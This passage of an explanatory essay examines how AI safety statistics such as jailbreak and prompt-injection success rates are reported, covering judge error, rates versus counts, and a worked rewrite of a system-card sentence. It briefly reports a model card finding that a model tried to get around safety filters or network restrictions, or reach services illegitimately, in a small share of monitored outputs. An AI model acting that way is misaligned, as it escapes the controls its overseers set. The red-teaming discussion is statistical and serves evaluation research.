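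The times also measure the effort to *find* a jailbreak, and using a known one can be much quicker. Jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness worked on it, while the second required AISI to invent a new attack. If someone published that attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might also need only a few minutes. AISI also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because its answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to follow.

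### Headcounts and incident counts

OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and journalists converted this to 1.2 million people. The headcount made these signs harder to dismiss as rare, but readers can easily mistake such a figure for the number of people ChatGPT has harmed.

A rate reported without a count doesn't show how many cases occurred. The summary of Anthropic's Opus 5 card reports that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored inside the company. That could mean fewer than ten cases in 100,000 outputs, or fewer than 1,000 in ten million. The rate is useful for comparing Opus 5 with another model, but a security team that has to investigate each case needs the count.

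Counts can also be misleadingly compared with counts of something else. VentureBeat compared the 500 or more previously unknown software flaws that Opus 4.6 had found with 75 flaws that Google tracked in 2024, and noted that the first number was over six times the second. Google had counted flaws that attackers were already exploiting. VentureBeat acknowledged this difference, but readers will remember the ratio more easily than the caveat.

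### Four recommendations for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to compare attack success rates should:

1. Define what the rate measures, including what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest and what the attacker can do.
2. Compare only quantities of the same kind, and check that a difference between them would support the claim. A one-shot rate against a best-of-392 rate fails this test.
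3. Check that a model which complied with the test prompts really would be doing something harmful by the stated definition.
4. Report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and type of jailbreak, and correct the rates if its errors differ.

The correction in the fourth recommendation follows from the formula for the published rate. Solving it for the true share of harmful replies gives

(published rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

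For the judge in the earlier example, which catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a published rate of 2.88% is corrected to (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 1%. When harm is rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the judge's false positive rate. It would be about 0.4% if the false positive rate were 2.5%, and about 1.6% if it were 1.5%. A developer would have to check thousands of harmless replies to distinguish between these false positive rates, so it may be better to read every flagged reply when there are only a few hundred.

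Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers usually can't correct a bad comparison unless the researchers recorded the individual results in detail. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that some testing doesn't need a rate, because one example of a model doing something dangerous can be enough to show that the problem exists.

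Their advice is for researchers and doesn't cover severity or how to explain a rate to the public. The best evidence on that still comes from medicine.

### Where the medical analogy fails

Three pieces of medical advice seem to apply to AI: naming the unit, giving absolute rates alongside relative ones, and using numbers as well as verbal labels. Naming the unit has the strongest support, because people made the same mistake about rain as about fluoxetine, which suggests the problem is with percentages in general. But AI harms differ from side effects in ways that a rate doesn't show, even when readers understand it perfectly.

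An overall success rate can mislead because attackers choose which attacks to use. If 2 of 100 known attacks work every time and the other 98 never do, an attacker who knows which two work will always succeed. The statement "Attacks succeed 2 times in 100" is accurate, and a grid with two coloured symbols would be easy to read, but both make success look like a matter of chance. Repeated attempts can also distort the rate. In Anthropic's prize contest, each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, but could fail any number of times. A contestant who succeeded on the 500th try would have added one success and 499 failures, making the model look safer than a contestant who succeeded on the first try and stopped.

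An AI harm rate should be reported with the versions of both the model and the test, because both change quickly, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same for years. The October version of ChatGPT's model did far better than the August one on mental health, but slightly worse on extremism, where its score fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 63% of the time within 100 attempts. The Opus 4.6 card gives the same model 16.5% within 100 attempts, because Anthropic had by then corrected grading errors in the benchmark and dropped attacks that came from the user. Comparing the old 63% with the 14.8% for Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning would suggest a huge improvement, but on the revised test the rate fell only from 16.5% to 14.8%.

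The person harmed by an AI system may not be its user. A patient who takes a drug usually bears its side effects, so a rate such as "3 in 100 patients" covers the people at risk. If a chatbot writes a convincing phishing message, the victims are the people who receive it, and they may never have used a chatbot. One successful attack could also expose the records of thousands of customers. Neither a rate per user nor a rate per attempt includes these people in its denominator, even when it is written as a simple frequency.

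### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "Model B blocks 98% of prompt injection attacks." The developer could add the missing information one step at a time.

| What the step adds | Wording |
|---|---|
| Unit of count | "Attacks succeeded in 100 of 5,000 attempts (2%)." |
| Test population | "Testers invented the 50 office tasks and chose attacks that had worked on earlier models." |
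| Number of attempts | "They made 100 attempts on each task and succeeded at least once on 12 tasks." |
| Judge error | "A program counted the successes. Reviewers confirmed 80 of the 100, on 10 tasks, and found none that it had missed in a random 500 of the other attempts." |
| Severity | "Eight of the 80 exposed private files, and the rest added an unwanted link to a document." |
| Comparison | "On the same test, reviewers confirmed 160 successes against Model A, including eight that exposed private files." |
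| Limits for one user | "These figures do not give any one user's risk, which also depends on who attacks that user and what the model can reach." |

Several of these steps change the conclusion. Model B blocked 98% of attempts, but by the program's count it resisted every attempt on only 38 of the 50 tasks, or 76%. The reviewers' check lowers the success rate to 1.6%, but by the rule of three the program could have missed about 29 successes, which would raise the rate to 2.2%. Model B halved the number of successful attacks in the comparison, but the severity figures show no reduction in the worst ones.

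The full version has about 125 words, compared with eight in the original sentence. In medicine, people understood short, well-organised tables much better than dense text, but adding instructions to one table made single numbers harder to find. If the same is true of AI reports, a developer that printed all 125 words as a paragraph might lose many of the readers it was trying to help. Journalists would still quote only one sentence of it.

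A shorter version could go in the summary: "In a test with 50 invented office tasks and 100 attacks on each, 80 of 5,000 attacks on Model B succeeded, compared with 160 on Model A. Eight attacks on each model exposed private files. These figures don't give any one user's risk." The number of tasks affected and the check on the judge could go in a table underneath. This version is still five times as long as the original, but a company deciding whether to let Model B open its files would learn that the upgrade hadn't made those files safer in the test.
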